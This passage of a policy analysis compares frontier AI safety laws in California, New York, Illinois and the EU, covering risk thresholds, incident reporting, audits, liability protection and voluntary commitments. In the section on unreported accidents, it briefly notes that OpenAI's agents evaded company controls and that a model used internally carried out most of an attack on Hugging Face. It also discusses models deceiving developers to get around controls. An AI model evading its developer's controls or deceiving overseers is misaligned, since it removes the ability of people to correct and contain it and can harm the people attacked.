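The main duties in California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) apply to developers that have more than $500m in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. Before releasing a model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of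 the risk from using their models internally.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control. The damage threshold is ten times the $100m that Trout uses for a catastrophe.

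New York's legislature passed a different bill in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing it with California's law almost word for word. Legislators got a few stronger provisions restored, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates a developer-funded oversight office that can write further reporting rules.

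Illinois adopted the same template in July 2026 and added a yearly audit. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. Developers must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report. An earlier version of California's bill also required yearly audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

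The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
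|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500m of revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Large frontier developers, with the same $500m threshold | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety plan, report on new models and incidents | Same, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the office's costs | Same template, plus a yearly independent audit | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents |
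| Who first judges the risk | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who can overrule that judgement | Nobody before release | Nobody before release | Nobody before release | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

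### Whose estimate counts

Under California's law, the developer chooses the thresholds at which it will treat a model as dangerous, decides whether a model has reached them and selects the precautions. A developer that thinks catastrophe is almost impossible can write a plan with few safeguards and comply by following it. It can also weaken an existing plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

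The law holds developers to promises they have not withdrawn. This counters competitive pressure better than it corrects underestimation of risk. A developer that understood the risk when it wrote its plan may still be tempted to skip a safeguard when a rival is about to release a better model. The threat of a penalty gives its safety staff an argument for keeping to the plan.

The penalty is small, however. Suppose the developer in the worked example had promised to install the $200m safeguard but believes it is worth only $10m to the company. It would expect to gain $190m a year by breaking the promise. In California, the attorney general would have to prove about 190 violations for the penalties to cancel that gain. In New York it would take 64, because later violations cost $3m each. Neither law specifies how to count a safeguard that is missing all year. If the developer had $10bn of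 turnover, the largest EU fine would be $300m, enough to deter it if the chance of paying the maximum was above 63%. In America, breaking the promise might still cost the developer more than the penalties, since a victim could cite the breach in a negligence suit.

The California and New York laws each contain one clause under which a view of the risk other than the developer's can matter. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A court could therefore penalise a developer that sincerely but unreasonably believed the risk was low. But the attorney general would first have to show that the statement was false or misleading, which is difficult when it concerns the probability of something that has never happened. Neither law requires developers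 to state that probability as a number.

### One disputed release under all four laws

Suppose a developer's plan forbids it to release a model if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is above 0.1%. The developer's own staff put the chance at 0.01%, but an outside evaluator it hired puts the chance at 1% and advises against release.

In California, the developer can go ahead, because its own assessment is below its own threshold. It must publish a summary of that assessment and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not expressly require it to publish the evaluators' disagreement, although omitting it might make the summary misleading. If the plan had promised not to release a model without the evaluator's consent, going ahead would break the law, but the penalty would be a fine. SB 53 gives no official the power to block the release.

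The law protects the developer's risk staff from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general. This protection covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would not extend to the outside evaluator.

New York forbids a large developer to deploy a model without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but does not cover whether the model is safe. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the bill that legislators originally passed would have barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself judged to be an unreasonable risk. That rule would not have stopped the release in this example either, because the developer judges the risk to be negligible.

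In Illinois, an auditor would examine the decision. According to *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for California legislators, the auditor's report must include any material departure from the law, the reasons for it and a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls. The auditor might therefore criticise the developer for ignoring its plan's procedure for resolving disagreements. But if the developer followed the plan, the auditor could find it compliant while privately agreeing with the evaluator about the danger. Audits are annual, so this one could come months after the release.

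In the EU, the evaluator could not stop the release, but the Commission could. The Commission can demand documents and can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict access to the model or withdraw it, and can fine a developer that refuses. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. The developer does not need approval in advance, however, so the model may already be on sale when the Commission acts.

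The EU rule is closest to the two-stage testing rule in the economic models, but the two-stage rule lets the regulator limit access before the first release. A draft federal bill falls between the Illinois and EU laws. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it, licensed auditors would visit large developers twice a year and judge whether their safety plans were adequate and whether they followed them. Auditors could not block a model, but a federal centre could refer the matter to the attorney general.

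### Accidents that developers need not report

Several of the break-ins of 2026 would probably not have been reportable in California, where SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it.

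The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and did far less than $1bn of damage, so it would have to fit the last category. OpenAI's agents evaded its controls, but lawyers could argue about whether they deceived the company and what the test was designed to bring out. Anthropic's six runs seem less likely to meet the definition, because they resulted from a mistake in setting up the tests.

Leaving out near misses is a weakness in laws meant to correct mistaken beliefs, because reports of them could help correct those beliefs. New York's oversight office can require further reports by regulation and might be able to include near misses without a new law.

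California and New York require safety plans to address models that a developer uses internally, as OpenAI was using the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The EU's duties, by contrast, apply to models on the European market, and the Act's preamble suggests that they often won't cover a model used purely for internal work.

### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

California legislators also considered rewarding developers for a voluntary safety check. Under an early draft of SB 813, a private organisation approved by the attorney general could have certified a developer's model. If the model later injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certification as an affirmative defence to defeat the claim. A later draft replaced this with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so courts would have assumed that a certified developer had been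 careful unless the victim proved otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes both drafts in its history of the bill.

Neither protection survived in the version of SB 813 that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Under that version, audits remain voluntary, and an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit about harm. The law also prevents anyone from being liable solely for failing to meet one of its standards.

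Liability protection is a subsidy that accident victims pay for instead of taxpayers. The developer in the worked example has $10bn to lose and faces a 1% yearly risk, which the $200m safeguard would halve. To calculate what the protection is worth to this developer, suppose that certification requires the safeguard and that victims would always win their lawsuits against an uncertified developer. An optimistic developer thinks the risk is 0.2% and the safeguard would cut it to 0.1%.

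| Effect of certification in court | Yearly saving, accurate beliefs | Yearly saving, optimistic developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50m | $10m |
| Defeats a tenth of claims | $55m | $11m |
| Defeats half of claims | $75m | $15m |
| Defeats all claims | $100m | $20m |

Even complete protection from liability would not persuade either developer to buy the safeguard. The larger problem is that this protection, unlike a cash subsidy, is worth five times as much to the developer with accurate beliefs as to the optimist, who doesn't expect to be sued. Like liability itself, it therefore has the least effect on the developers who underestimate the risk most.

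The protection could also do harm. Under ordinary liability, a developer would save $50m by installing the safeguard. A certified developer with a complete defence would save nothing by installing it if the certifier did not require it, so the developer would have a strong incentive to look for an undemanding certifier. Protection is easier to justify if certifiers know which precautions work and courts do not, because the promise of a defence then gives developers a clear standard to meet.

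The remaining parts of SB 813 mainly provide a way to identify competent auditors. By the start of 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, it bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, protects whistleblowers and allows the agency to remove auditors who break the rules. Neither law pays developers for passing an audit. A good report might impress customers or insurers, but the state must publish a statement that it does not endorse any AI system.

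SB 813 lets developers pay these organisations at market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the result. An auditor may still be lenient in the hope of having its contract renewed. Anthropic has suggested government funding or pooled funding from several sources, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. This would subsidise audits rather than safety measures themselves, and could make an audit mandate work better.

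SB 53 could lead to another subsidy. It sets up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to support safe AI research, but this provision takes effect only if legislators fund it.

### Commitments without a law

Voluntary commitments can go further than these laws require, but a company can withdraw them. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the promise and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This fits the view that competition prevents developers from acting on risks they acknowledge. Even if the promise had been part of the safety plan that California requires, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the change and the reasons for it.

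On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI safety. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is legally unenforceable, but it may help if each company is willing to take precautions as long as its rivals do, because an outside auditor could show whether the rivals had taken them. It would do less to restrain a company that believes the precautions are pointless, since that company would lose only some goodwill by abandoning them.

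Some of the same companies have asked for binding rules. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, as Reuters reported. In a June 2026 essay that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, Dario Amodei compared frontier models to aeroplanes and proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Under his proposal, outside experts would test the most powerful models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government would block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

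Anthropic's accompanying proposal would also address the disputed release more directly than any of the state laws. Evaluators would have access to the company's unredacted risk report and most capable models, then publish a review stating whether they disagreed with the company's risk estimate. This would give the public a second assessment of the risk, but it would not by itself stop the release.

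A company's support for a mandate may depend on how much the mandate would cost it. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, legislators amended the Illinois bill partly in response to Anthropic's concerns about auditors' qualifications and the contents of the audit. Large companies can afford compliance staff more easily than small competitors, but the $500m revenue threshold exempts most small companies from the main duties. Amodei's proposal would cost his own company much more if a model failed, so it is better evidence that he sincerely wants regulation, although it costs the company nothing until it is enacted.

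### Objections to mandates

Critics argue that legislators cannot write technical standards that will stay useful. The state laws partly avoid this problem by letting developers write their own plans, but optimistic developers can then keep relying on their own risk estimates. The laws' computing-power thresholds can still go out of date. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, the model could fall outside the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but legislators have to adopt them, whereas the European Commission can change its threshold itself.

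An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to publish standards, since an expert body can revise them faster than a legislature can. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the necessary expertise in medicine, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI. The signed law drops the commission and relies on working groups to advise the agency. The Chamber's argument is weaker for a law that covers only catastrophic risks from a few frontier developers, because such a law requires fewer kinds of expertise.

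A second objection is that compliance becomes paperwork. This is a fair criticism of a rule that only requires a company to publish a plan, and an audit of whether the company followed its plan can still miss that the plan underestimates the risk. Supervisors approved German banks' risk models, yet the banks' estimates were too low. Requiring auditors to judge the plan's adequacy would help, but only if qualified auditors exist. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it had no complete standards for audits or for auditors' conduct.

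The committee's analysis describes that shortage as both the main obstacle to compulsory audits and a reason to build the system that the trade groups found lacking. A mandate can also create demand for auditors, who would otherwise have few customers. Illinois has delayed its first audits until 2028, which gives auditors some time to prepare. Companies may still meet the deadline by hiring auditors who can check documents but cannot test a frontier model. The requirement for proven expertise makes this less likely if officials enforce it.

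Developers also complain about conflicting state laws. TechNet, a trade association, cited separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that state standards might be technically incompatible. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But the three frontier laws so far are similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. California and New York also let officials accept federal incident reports in place of state ones if the federal standard is at least as strict. The objection would be stronger if states began requiring different safeguards instead of similar documents.

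The remaining worry is that developers will move away or fall behind foreign competitors. A developer could not avoid New York's law by moving its head office, because the law applies to any frontier model operating even partly in the state. It would have to give up its customers there, and a foreign company selling to them would face the same duties. In other markets, a foreign rival could still gain from weaker rules in its own country.

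How much a foreign rival gained from a mandate would depend on what the mandate required. Publishing a plan is cheap, and even the $200m safeguard is small beside what leading developers spend on computing power. Delay can cost more. If a regulator held back a product with sales of $6bn a year, each month of delay would postpone $500m of sales. A rule like Amodei's would therefore need quick decisions and a test that safe models usually pass. Neither requirement fully answers the competition objection, because a rival abroad could release a dangerous model while the safer developer waited. An agreement between governments would deal with that problem better than a subsidy or mandate in one country.

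### Enforcement up to December 2026

By December 2026, only California's law and the EU's duties for general-purpose models had come into force. The European Commission had gained the power to fine developers four months earlier. New York's and Illinois's laws were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so officials there could not enforce them in 2026, the year of the Hugging Face attack.

California's record was hard for outsiders to judge because incident reports and assessments of internal risk are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year, starting on 1 January 2027. New York's first report is due a year later. A low total could mean that few serious incidents occurred, that developers failed to notice incidents, or that the definition excluded most of them.

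Evidence about audits will take longer. Illinois's audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, which is also California's deadline for setting criteria for expert auditors. A designated organisation in California need not report on its methods until at least a year after designation, so its first report may not appear before 2029.

Even then, researchers will struggle to measure what the laws achieved. They could compare Michigan's tank owners with those in Illinois and Indiana, but the same few AI developers operate under all the state laws. The yearly audits allow a more modest test if auditors record each departure from a safety plan. Researchers can then see whether departures become rarer and whether developers respond by improving their conduct or by promising less.
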